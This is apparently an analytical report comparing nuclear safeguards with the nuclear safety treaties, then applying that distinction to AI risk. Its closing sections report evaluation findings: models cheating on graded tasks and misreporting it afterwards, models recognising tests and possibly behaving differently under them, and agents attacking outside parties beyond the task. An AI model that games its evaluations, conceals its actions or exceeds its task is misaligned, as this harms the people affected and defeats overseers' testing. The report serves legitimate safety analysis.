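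None of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant, so the loss to reactor safety is small. Two other lapses deserve more attention. China, which runs one of the world's largest reactor fleets, sent its report after the deadline, which left the other parties less time to study it. Peer review should help countries like Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear power plant and is about to start its first reactor, but Bangladesh is among the three parties that did not respond to their written questions.

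Embarrassment and reminders have some effect. At the 2014 meeting, three years after Fukushima, seven parties stayed away and 34 asked no questions. Before the 2017 meeting, its president reminded the parties directly of their obligations. Attendance rose to 77 of 80, and all but one party sent a report. By 2026, attendance had fallen from 96% to about 89%, and the share of parties that reported had fallen from 99% to 87%.

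### Fukushima as a test of the convention

The parties had held four review meetings before the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, and Japan's report for the fifth is dated September 2010. Japan's reports presented its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), as independent. Čavoški, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, argues that Japan had breached the convention on several points and that the review process had failed to prevent the disaster.

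Her first point is about the regulator, NISA. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear energy. The minister could grant and revoke reactor licences, and NISA did the supporting paperwork. NISA had several times asked power companies to arrange for people to ask pro-nuclear questions at government seminars. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament later wrote that the regulator's independence from politicians, ministries and operators "was a mockery".

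NISA was also slow. In 2000 the ministry learned that the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had falsified inspection records. The ministry passed the case to NISA when it created the agency in 2001, but the public heard about it only in 2002. That year the public also learned that TEPCO had faked a leak test on a reactor's containment a decade earlier, while government inspectors were present.

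Čavoški's other main point concerns the plant's site and design. The first licences, from 1966, assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, which TEPCO later raised to 5.7 metres. Historical records described a tsunami of up to 38 metres on the Sanriku coast in 1896. By Čavoški's account, TEPCO concluded that the plant should be able to withstand a wave of more than 15 metres but left the existing defences as they were. It sent tsunami estimates to NISA in September 2009 and March 2011, and NISA gave it no specific instructions. Most of the emergency generators were in basements, where a single flood could disable them together.

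She counts these failures as breaches of the articles on old plants, siting and design. She also cites the emergency response, in which officials had computer forecasts of where the radioactivity would spread but did not share them with the public.

Čavoški's argument about the regulator is the most convincing. Article 8 requires an effective separation, and an organisation chart was enough to show that Japan did not have one. The argument about the tsunami is harder to make under the treaty, which gives no required height and no method for calculating one. Čavoški fills the gap with IAEA standards. Under these, countries should collect historical records of natural hazards, but the standards are not binding and the convention does not mention them by name. Her weakest claim is that TEPCO grossly violated Article 6 by turning down a newer containment design. It rests on press reports, and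 Article 6 requires only improvements that are reasonably practicable. No state has tested any of these claims by holding Japan legally responsible. Čavoški suggests that countries with reactors may not want to set a precedent.

Peer review missed the tsunami danger because foreign officials were reading a report on Japan's national programme and had a few hours to discuss it. TEPCO and NISA had the worrying tsunami estimates, and a reviewer in Vienna could not have asked for them without knowing they existed.

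Outside experts did notice the regulator's lack of independence. An IAEA review mission raised the problem in 2007 and made recommendations, which Japan did not follow at the time. This counts against Čavoški's preferred remedy of having experts carry out the reviews. Experts might well have asked better questions about tsunamis, but they had already given the right advice about the regulator four years before the accident, and nobody could make Japan take it. In September 2012, after the meltdowns, Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator attached to the environment ministry.

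### The failed amendment and the Vienna Declaration

The parties' first scheduled meeting after the accident opened three weeks later. They agreed to hold a special meeting in August 2012, where Switzerland and Russia proposed changes to the treaty.

The Swiss plan went further than Russia's on openness. It would have required periodic outside reviews of every national regulator, with published findings, and outside reviews of plant design and operation. It would also have made national reports public and deleted the rule that keeps the debates confidential. Russia wanted regular reassessment of existing plants based on IAEA standards. The parties sent both proposals to a working group, which mostly rewrote guidance documents.

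In December 2013 Switzerland tried again with a much narrower text. It would have added a paragraph to Article 18 saying that plants must be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases "causing long-term off site contamination". The paragraph would have applied the same objectives to existing plants, to identify and carry out suitable improvements. The requirement for existing plants was the expensive part, because it is much harder to add protection to a reactor that has been running for thirty years than to include it in a new design.

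At the 2014 review meeting, only the United States and Canada voted against sending the proposed amendment to a diplomatic conference. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 with 71 parties present and did not adopt the amendment. Russia and the United States were among the major nuclear states that opposed it. In *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, Hibbs (2015) points to resistance from some countries with older reactors.

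The opponents of the amendment had old reactors, but they also had serious arguments. They said that Article 18 already covered the point and that the new guidance dealt with the lessons of Fukushima. An amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only for those parties. The opponents worried that this could take many years and leave some countries bound by the stricter rule and others by the old one. The French regulator warned that the world would also have two levels of safety without the amendment, because European Union countries already had a binding directive with similar aims.

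Instead of amending the treaty, the parties unanimously adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. Its first principle repeats much of the Swiss proposal's wording but applies it to new plants. For existing plants, states are to carry out regular safety assessments and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Under the third principle, national regulators are to take account of IAEA standards. All three principles are meant to guide the parties "as appropriate", and the convention already used the word "appropriate" often.

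Opinions differ on whether the declaration changed much. At the 2017 review meeting, most parties with nuclear power said they had no difficulty with its principles, and the 2026 summary again found "continued alignment". But in a 2018 news post, the Swiss regulator called the early results "sobering", because Japan was the only country outside Europe that had introduced concrete requirements to upgrade old plants. Both accounts could be accurate, because a country can easily report that it is in line with a principle that asks for whatever improvements it finds practicable.

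The parties achieved more by changing procedure. They can amend their guidance documents by consensus, without ratification, and in this way they made some of the changes Switzerland had asked for in 2012. Since 2017, national reports have been published after each meeting, and the public summary now lists which parties reported and which did not. The debates are still confidential because the parties never amended Article 27.

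### Whether peer review makes plants safer

According to the IAEA's guide, writing the report makes a country examine its own arrangements, foreign regulators ask questions that officials at home may have stopped asking, and problems recorded at one meeting are raised again at the next. It also says that the first ten years of meetings showed countries learning technical lessons and improving their plants. However, the IAEA runs the meetings, and the guide gives no figures to support these claims.

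The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is good evidence that sharing reports of malfunctions can prevent accidents. A valve stuck open, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to believe that the reactor had enough cooling water. Part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck before, with the same misleading readings, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and at Beznau in Switzerland. The operators there had understood the problem in time, but the staff at Three Mile Island had never heard about either event. The US regulator had received a report on Davis-Besse but had not passed on the lesson, and it learned of Beznau only after the accident.

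The convention's review meetings take place every three years, so they are a slow way to warn operators about equipment faults such as a defective valve. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run a separate, older system for reporting such incidents. National regulators can order changes and shut a reactor down. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, runs its own peer reviews of plants. The IAEA also sends teams to examine how a plant operates when a government invites them, and since Fukushima it has coordinated the timing of these visits with WANO's reviews.

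If a plant installs a better backup generator, the national report will mention it whatever prompted the change. The regulator may have ordered it, a WANO team may have recommended it, or the government may have expected a difficult question at the review meeting in Vienna. These influences are especially hard to separate in the United States, where the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) lists both the regulator and the operators' own institute as having prepared it.

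France's results show the same difficulty. Besides the praise, the 2026 review identified two key issues for the French regulator, which has to examine several applications for new reactors at once and take a position on running existing reactors for more than 60 years. Both are sensible concerns, but the regulator would have had to deal with them even without the convention.

Accident statistics cannot show whether the convention made a difference either. Burns organises his history around three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Two happened in the thirty years before the convention took effect in October 1996, and one in the thirty years after. If the convention had no effect and each accident was equally likely to fall in either period, there would still be a 50% chance of one accident or none in the later period. More reactors were operating in that period, so its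 record is somewhat better than the raw count suggests, but three accidents are far too few to show an effect. There is also no good comparison group, because by 2021 all but one of the IAEA member states with an operating nuclear power plant had joined.

A more useful test would be to follow the 164 challenges from 2026 to the next review meeting, in April 2029, and check how many the countries had resolved and how many of those were already on the regulator's list before the review. At least part of this is feasible, because countries are supposed to report on their progress and most of their reports should be public.

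Until someone does this, the case for the convention rests mostly on how it ought to work. It probably helps regulators who want to improve and need ideas, or who need an outside opinion to show their own ministers. There is little sign that it can get an unwilling government to change. Kamminga called it disappointing, partly because it lacks even the mild procedures that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer uses when a party fails to comply.

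Burns is more forgiving. He argues that improving technical guidance and national rules after Fukushima was more productive than rewriting treaties would have been, and he notes that recent assessments of the incentive approach are more favourable than early ones, though still cautious. Events in 2015 lend his view some support, as the United States and Russia would not accept one additional paragraph on reactor design. It seems very unlikely that either would have joined a treaty that let foreign inspectors enter its power plants and close them.

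## What separates the two regimes, tested on cases that fall between them

Intent only roughly separates safeguards, which deal with intended harm, from the safety treaties, which deal with unintended harm. A government can break its safeguards agreement without wanting a bomb, and soldiers or saboteurs can wreck a reactor on purpose, so the distinction is too loose to carry over to AI.

### Four questions for each regime

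| | Safeguards regime | Safety regime |
|---|---|---|
| What wrong does it address? | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes | Accidents at civil nuclear plants and the harm they cause |
| Who might want the harm? | The government that owns or licenses the plant | Nobody |
| Who checks what? | IAEA inspectors check the material, the accounts and signs of undeclared work | National regulators check the plants, and officials from other countries review the national reports |
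| What follows a failure? | The IAEA's Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Other parties can criticise the state at a review meeting; after an accident, the state may have to notify others and can ask for help |

Motive explains most of the other differences between the regimes. If the government might be taking the plutonium, its word is not enough and outsiders have to measure. If nobody wants the accident, the government's own report is a reasonable starting point, since the country with the reactor usually suffers first and worst. This reasoning works less well when much of the fallout would land abroad, because the government has less reason to pay for protection than its neighbours would like. It also fails when a government wrongly believes its plants are safe, as Japan's did.

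On paper, the regimes differ most in what follows a failure. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered the country to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply. The sanctions lapsed under a nuclear deal in 2015 and returned in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The association expects no such action on the report of September 2026, because Russia and China, which can both veto Council action, voted against it on the Board. A safeguards violation can therefore lead to years of sanctions or just a critical resolution, depending largely on a country's allies. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no procedure that could lead to sanctions.

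### One set of inspectors for both tasks

The IAEA's founders did not plan this split. Article XII of the agency's Statute (reprinted in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974) gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data". The same inspectors were to account for nuclear material, check that nobody used it for a military purpose, and confirm that the project followed the agency's health and safety measures. In theory, a report of unsafe working practices at a reactor could have reached the Security Council by the same route as a report of missing plutonium. But these rules applied only to projects that the agency assisted or that states had asked it to supervise.

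The NPT separated safeguards from safety oversight. It required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but only to check that nuclear material was not being diverted to weapons. These states probably wanted that limit because they had agreed to prove that they were not building bombs, but not to let foreigners supervise their power stations.

No global treaty was devoted to plant accidents until 1986. Burns' history in Nick and Burns suggests that it took an accident with consequences abroad to produce one. After Three Mile Island in 1979, the United States tried to start negotiations on an emergency assistance treaty, but governments settled for two sets of non-binding guidelines, published in 1984 and 1985. In 1986, Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had told other countries about the accident, and within months negotiators had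 turned the guidelines into the treaties on notification and assistance.

Burns also cites the break-up of the Soviet Union and German reunification as reasons governments returned to the idea of a treaty on plant safety. But the conference that led to the treaty met three months before the Soviet Union dissolved, so the break-up cannot have started the process, though it may have made the drafting easier.

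Accidents led governments to want safety treaties, but they don't explain why the treaties have no inspectors. Carlton Stoiber, who helped negotiate the safety conventions, wrote that the 1986 treaties are full of "weasel words", which let a state decide for itself what to do and what to tell others. Governments with nuclear power programmes did not want the IAEA to intervene in their domestic affairs, even after an accident. So although the lack of a safety treaty before Chernobyl was largely due to neglect, governments left inspectors out of the later treaties on purpose.

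### A secret plant with a perfect safety record

A country that secretly builds an enrichment plant violates its safeguards agreement even if it runs the plant impeccably, wants only cheap reactor fuel, and is hiding the plant only from foreign competitors. It had to declare the plant whatever its reasons. The standard agreement also lets the IAEA's Board act if the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material. Suspicion of governments shaped the safeguards system, but the Board does not have to prove a bad motive.

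The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only power plants, so it would not apply to this enrichment plant even if it leaked. It also did not cover the fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, where in 1999 workers poured too much enriched uranium solution into a tank and set off a chain reaction that killed two of them. Japan was a party to the convention at the time.

### Theft and sabotage

If a gang steals plutonium from a power company, the state is a victim, not a suspect. Safeguards inspectors may later notice that the material is missing, but they do not guard it. Sabotage is different because the result may look just like an accident. A containment building holds in radioactivity whether a broken valve or a bomb caused the fuel to melt.

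Engineers cannot treat sabotage as another kind of equipment failure. Suppose each of two cooling pumps fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail about once in a million attempts. A saboteur who knows the plant will disable both, so the second pump gives far less protection against sabotage than against random failure.

States therefore developed nuclear security as a separate branch of law. Its main treaty, the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, at first dealt mostly with material in international transport, as the IAEA noted in 1994. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, states agreed on an amendment that extended the treaty to nuclear facilities and to material that stays within a country. The amendment took effect in 2016. The treaty has no international inspectors, and each state remains responsible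 for protecting its own facilities and material.

The need for secrecy is one reason to keep security separate from safety. Eugénie Vial, then deputy head of France's safeguards authority, writes in *The French Touch of the 3S Concept* (2021) that transparency is the key word of French safety law, whereas confidentiality is an important part of security. A public report on a plant's flood defences helps its neighbours without making a flood more likely, but a public report on its guards' shifts would help a thief.

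### Military reactors and lost bombs

Both regimes largely exclude military activity. In January 1966 an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and dropped four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the countryside.

An accident with a US nuclear bomb today would not count as diversion, because the NPT recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state. The Convention on Nuclear Safety would not apply to a bomb either. The Early Notification Convention covers all reactors, including military ones, but lets states choose whether to report a weapons accident.

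Some governments wanted the Convention on Nuclear Safety to cover military reactors, research reactors and ships. The negotiators limited it to civil power plants so that the reviews would focus on the greatest risks. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, India declared when it signed that the convention should cover military plants too. The declaration did not change the treaty, and India risked little by making it, since the other nuclear powers were very unlikely to agree. A report on a military reactor could reveal how much plutonium a country makes or how its submarines work.

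### Zaporizhzhia and the bombed sites in Iran

In March 2022, Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear power plant in Europe. Presumably neither army wants a meltdown there, so this is not ordinary sabotage. But the danger comes from deliberate military decisions, so better equipment or training at the plant would remove only part of it. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* says Russia has exposed nuclear plants to risks they are "neither designed nor licensed to endure".

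The safety convention relies on each government to regulate the plants on its territory. Ukraine still has that duty at Zaporizhzhia, but its regulator has no effective control there, and the Ukrainian licence holder cannot do its job while unauthorised people are on the site. Russia claims jurisdiction over the plant and tried to report on it at the 2026 review meeting. The British government objected that only Ukraine may do so, and the IAEA also regards the plant as Ukrainian. Accepting Russia's report would have given the other parties a report from the side that controls the plant, but it would also have gone some way towards recognising the seizure.

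Safeguards do not solve the problem at Zaporizhzhia, because occupying a plant is not in itself diversion of nuclear material. The IAEA has kept staff there since September 2022. They can observe and report on the plant's condition, but they cannot order either army to leave or to stop firing.

In Iran, a safety argument has become part of a safeguards dispute. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September 2026 that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The IAEA had instead reported earlier that month Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency". On 24 September, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that danger at the sites is not the main obstacle, though the bombed buildings may well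 be dangerous. The safety convention provides no neutral expert to settle the question. It does not cover enrichment plants, and Iran has not joined it.

### Who pays for the damage

People whose land is contaminated may care less about the cause than about who will compensate them. Two main conventions govern nuclear liability: the Paris Convention of 1960, drawn up by the organisation that became the OECD, and the IAEA's Vienna Convention of 1963. Both make the plant's operator pay for nuclear damage without proof of fault. If a reactor leaks because a supplier delivered a faulty valve, the victims claim from the operator, not the supplier, and need to show only that the accident caused their loss.

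In return, the law usually limits how much the operator has to pay, although Germany, Japan and Switzerland set no limit (Vasquez Maignan 2024, workshop presentation). The operator must hold insurance or other financial security. Claims expire ten years after the accident, or thirty years for bodily injury under the newer rules. Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear them. These rules help a foreign victim only if the victim's country and the country where the accident happened belong to the same convention or have linked their conventions.

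Nuclear law does not always follow a disaster. Governments wrote the two liability conventions before any major reactor accident had crossed a border, partly to encourage a young industry that needed to know what it might owe. But many countries did not join. At the time of Chernobyl, the Soviet Union belonged to neither convention, and only ten countries, two of them with nuclear power plants, had ratified the Vienna Convention, as Burns recounts in Nick and Burns. A protocol linking the two conventions followed in 1988. During later talks on revising the Vienna Convention, experts discussed whether states should be liable, but they kept liability with the operator.

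The liability conventions draw the line between intended and unintended harm in yet another place. An operator generally has to pay for damage from sabotage, but not for damage caused directly by armed conflict. If shelling caused a meltdown at Zaporizhzhia, the victims could not use these conventions to make the operator pay.

### Countries in one regime but not the other

Because the treaties are separate, a country can join one without the other. India and Pakistan are outside the NPT and could join it only by giving up their nuclear weapons. Both run civil nuclear power plants, and both took part in the April 2026 review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose president was Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan. If the plant safety duties had been part of the NPT, the other parties would have had no treaty right to question either country about its reactors.

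Iran is the reverse case. Its foreign ministry said on 2 November 2026 that the country still adheres to the NPT, according to the Russian newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026). But in April the safety convention had 98 parties and six countries that had signed without ratifying, and Iran was in neither group. Israel, which is outside the NPT, was one of the six. IAEA inspectors check the fuel at Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant, but Iran does not have to report to other governments on how safely it runs the reactor. It can still invite IAEA safety experts.

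Separate treaties bring in some countries that a combined treaty would exclude. They also let a country choose the obligations it finds less troublesome. If Iran had still joined a combined treaty, it would have had to accept safety reviews as well as safeguards.

### Agreement in April and failure in May

The parties to the safety convention adopted their summary report by consensus on 24 April 2026. Four weeks later, the NPT review conference ended without a final document. The contrast looks like evidence that a separate safety regime protects technical work from political disputes, as its leaders want. At the April meeting, Grossi asked delegates to take geopolitical issues to other forums, and Mansoor called for a "non-political environment".

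The evidence is weak, partly because the NPT draft was harder to agree on than the safety parties' summary. The summary mostly records who took part, how many questions they asked, and shared concerns such as an ageing workforce and extreme weather. The NPT draft dealt with disarmament and with the nuclear programme of Iran, which the United States had bombed. Iran was not a party to the safety convention, so one of the two governments in that dispute had no vote in April.

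The parties to the nuclear safety conventions also fail to agree when the subject is expensive or politically awkward. In February 2015 they could not agree on Switzerland's proposed amendment on reactor design, and that May the NPT conference also failed to reach agreement.

Zaporizhzhia allows a closer comparison because it came up in both forums. Russia blocked the NPT document in 2022 over references to its occupation of the plant. In 2026 the safety parties, including Russia, accepted a sentence about a party that could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation "as a result of armed conflict". The sentence names neither Ukraine nor Russia. A footnote mentions disagreement over the plant and cites a separate report by the meeting's president. The technical setting may have helped the parties agree on this wording, but they may have accepted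 it only because it was so vague. The NPT conference might have accepted something similar.

The attempt to keep politics out disadvantages Ukraine, because its regulator considers the occupation the main safety problem at Zaporizhzhia, and a review that avoids the subject cannot address it.

### Gaps, duplicate work and the "3S" debate

Separate treaties leave gaps between them, as the Tokaimura and Palomares accidents illustrate, and individual countries can add more through reservations. The Chernobyl accident did most to bring about the safety convention, but the convention does not apply to the reactor's remains because Ukraine, according to NTI, made a reservation to exclude the structure around them.

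Separate systems also mean more inspections and paperwork. France has one authority each for safety, security and safeguards. Vial writes that the safety authority carries out more than 1,800 inspections a year, though many are in hospitals and laboratories, and the security authority carries out about 150. The IAEA and Euratom carried out another 334 safeguards inspections in 2019. Some plants must satisfy all of these bodies, and each needs different information.

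More seriously, a measure that helps in one field can do harm in another. A heavy locked door can keep a saboteur away from the cooling pumps but delay an engineer who needs to restart them. The IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* (2021) recommends that countries plan safety and security measures together. It grew out of a 2018 meeting with participants from 64 countries, who did not agree on a single model. Some countries said they meant to keep their existing arrangements.

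Since the early 2000s, IAEA documents have promoted closer links between safety, security and safeguards, often under the name "3S". France accepts the idea only in part. Vial sums up its position as "3S = 2 x 2S", meaning that safety should be linked with security, and security with safeguards, but safety and safeguards do not need a direct link.

The two links Vial supports have clear practical uses. French safety inspectors must pass on findings that matter for security. The security authority uses a central account of the country's nuclear material to detect theft, and the safeguards authority uses the same account to prepare France's reports to the IAEA. But she sees little use in adding safeguards information to safety licence applications. The applications are already long, the safeguards authority does not have access to them, and the IAEA and Euratom already collect the design information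 they need in their own formats.

This argument makes sense for France, but it may not hold everywhere. France is a nuclear-weapon state that had three established authorities and would have had to reorganise them. A country building its first reactor can plan the positions of cameras, pipes and emergency exits together. The United Arab Emirates made the nuclear regulator it set up in 2009 responsible for all three fields. But the treaties stayed separate, so the country still reports on reactor safety to the other parties to the safety convention and declares its nuclear material to the IAEA under another agreement.

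## Whether a misaligned AI system counts as an accident, a diversion or neither

Misalignment resembles an accident because no person chooses the harm, unlike misuse of AI, which resembles diversion. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, more than 20 governments, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from both intentional misuse and unintentional misalignment, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The comparison works for most of the ways in which AI systems fail, but it works badly when a system behaves differently under test, because engineers assume that a reactor does not react to inspection when they show that it is safe.

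### Five cases

The IAEA (2022) glossary of safety and security terms defines an accident as "any unintended event, including operating errors, equipment failures and other mishaps", whose consequences could matter for safety. The definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. This hardly matters at a reactor, where only people can intend anything. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an AI system can have intentions, but the dispute can be avoided by asking whether any person chose the harm and whether an inspector can trust what the system shows.

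Suppose a hospital uses a model to calculate drug doses, and the model reads a patient's weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms. At 5 milligrams per kilogram, the patient gets 770 milligrams instead of 350. This is plainly an accident. Testers can measure how often it happens by giving the model thousands of sample prescriptions, and the result will hold in real hospitals as long as the samples resemble real prescriptions. The error differs from most equipment failures mainly in scale. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, they all have the same fault, much as several reactors had the kind of valve that stuck at Three Mile Island.

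AI models commonly game their grading, getting a high score without doing what their developer intended. An agent might, for example, delete the tests a program fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for this behaviour in exercises where a model had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each exercise had rules, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break them. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

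Nobody had told the models to cheat, and AISI uses the word without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a design error, because the developer has trained the system towards a score that does not quite measure the task. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found only a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in a task more often when they reasoned for longer.

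A model that hides what it did from its developer is harder to classify. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not reliably report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misread the rules, so a false answer does not prove concealment. If a model did consistently give its developer false accounts of its actions, this would still be an accident by its cause, because no person chose it. But the developer would be in the position of a safeguards inspector, who has to check a declaration against independent evidence because it may be false. An AI system may produce false records without anyone having decided to deceive, whereas at a nuclear plant a person has to decide to falsify a record, as happened when TEPCO faked a leak test.

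Theft of model weights is a security matter, like theft of plutonium. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. If the thief then uses the model to design a weapon, that is also misuse. Unlike stealing plutonium, copying weights leaves the original in place, so a material balance would not detect the theft.

The last case is a developer that releases a system knowing it failed a safety test. The developer does not want anyone to get hurt but accepts the risk. Something similar happened before a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in 2018. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that the car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors.

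Researchers disagree about whether to call this kind of harm an accident. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage is closer to nuclear law. TEPCO had an estimate that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach Fukushima Daiichi and did not raise its defences, but the disaster that followed was still legally a nuclear accident. A regulator can revoke a licence whether or not the operator meant any harm. A knowing release therefore falls under safety, although a court might punish it more severely than an honest mistake.

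None of these five cases is diversion in the strict sense. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives a closer example, in which a government instructs an advanced AI system to develop new biological weapons.

### Why a perfect test record may prove little

Engineers can estimate how reliable a pump is by starting it many times and counting the failures. If it starts 3,000 times in a row, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. With no failures, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Although staff may behave differently when an inspector is watching, the pump works the same way, so the estimate carries over to normal service.

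An AI system may behave differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. Suppose a hypothetical model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks. It recognises 90% of tests and does nothing harmful in them, but behaves in the other 10% as it would in real use. Evaluators will then see harmful behaviour in 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the true rate.

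A perfect record is misleading in the same way. If the model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 2,700 of them as tests, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The evaluators can then rule out failure rates above about 1%, rather than the 0.1% they could if it had recognised none. They probably do not know which tests the model recognised, or how many. Running more tests does not help if the model recognises all of them.

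A related problem is that multiple layers of protection may miss the same faults. Suppose a developer runs two checks on a system before release, and each misses 1 in 100 faults. Out of a million faults, the first check misses 10,000. If the second check fails independently of the first, it misses 1 in 100 of those, which leaves 100, or 1 in 10,000 of the original faults. But if the faults that get past the first check are unusually likely to get past the second, many more will remain.

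| Number of checks | Share of faults that all checks miss, if they fail independently | Share of faults that all checks miss, if they have a common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 200 |

The right-hand column assumes that no check can detect 1 fault in 200, for example because the system behaves well whenever it recognises any check, and that the checks fail independently on all the other faults. The second check makes the system only about twice as safe, and the third adds almost nothing. Measuring the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem, since each of them still misses 1 in 100 faults overall. (Two checks can also do better than 1 in 10,000 if one is especially good at catching what the other misses.)

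At Fukushima Daiichi, a common cause, flooding, disabled all but one of the emergency generators. Engineers can reduce this danger by putting generators at different heights or using different designs. With AI, the common cause may be the system's own reaction to being checked, which moving equipment does not remove.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if their failures coincided perfectly. They then checked seven techniques for training safer AI systems against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that are easy to add to current training methods, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers, shared nearly all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques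 could fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations.

The analysis is theoretical, and some of its ratings are debatable. Dung and Mai warn of deception when discussing one technique, but their summary table lists that technique as not vulnerable to it. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which might fail for different reasons. Still, they find that two of the techniques have largely different weaknesses, so combining them might help. One has AI systems debate each other before a human judge, and the other alters a model's internal representations.

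### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model to get its best performance.

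The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies with closed models in the study, the newest model scored highest. Developers have since released newer models, which may well score higher.

The experiment shows what models can do when asked directly, but not whether they look for signs of a test unprompted or act differently when they find them. Li and colleagues treat the models' scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answered honestly. The public records of real use may also differ from what companies' customers do.

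There is also evidence that evaluators can build tests that models find hard to recognise. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance at telling the institute's real coding sessions from simulated ones. The study's main tests looked for sabotage of AI safety research and gave initial evidence against it in an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. But the institute warned that a model might attempt sabotage only when highly confident of not being caught. A realistic test makes such sabotage easier to find but cannot rule it out.

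### When a lower failure rate is hard to interpret

AISI's own testing produced a harder example. In July 2026, AISI set several models the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times. It reported that in 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise.

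To find out whether this was a one-off, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated security challenges for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They ran eight models through them and counted how often each attempted an attack on an outside party that the task did not include. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less. The targets were simulated, so the experiment harmed nobody.

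The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, attempted an attack in only 0.3% of runs. This is weaker evidence of a fix than a drop in failure rate from 60% to 0.3% would be after an engineer replaced a valve, because the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

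Awareness can also make a measured rate too high. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting back were fabricated. It might act more carefully if it believed the consequences were real, so its 32% rate may be too high. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but it mostly gave practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, not that the attack was out of bounds, so it might go further if the attack were easier.

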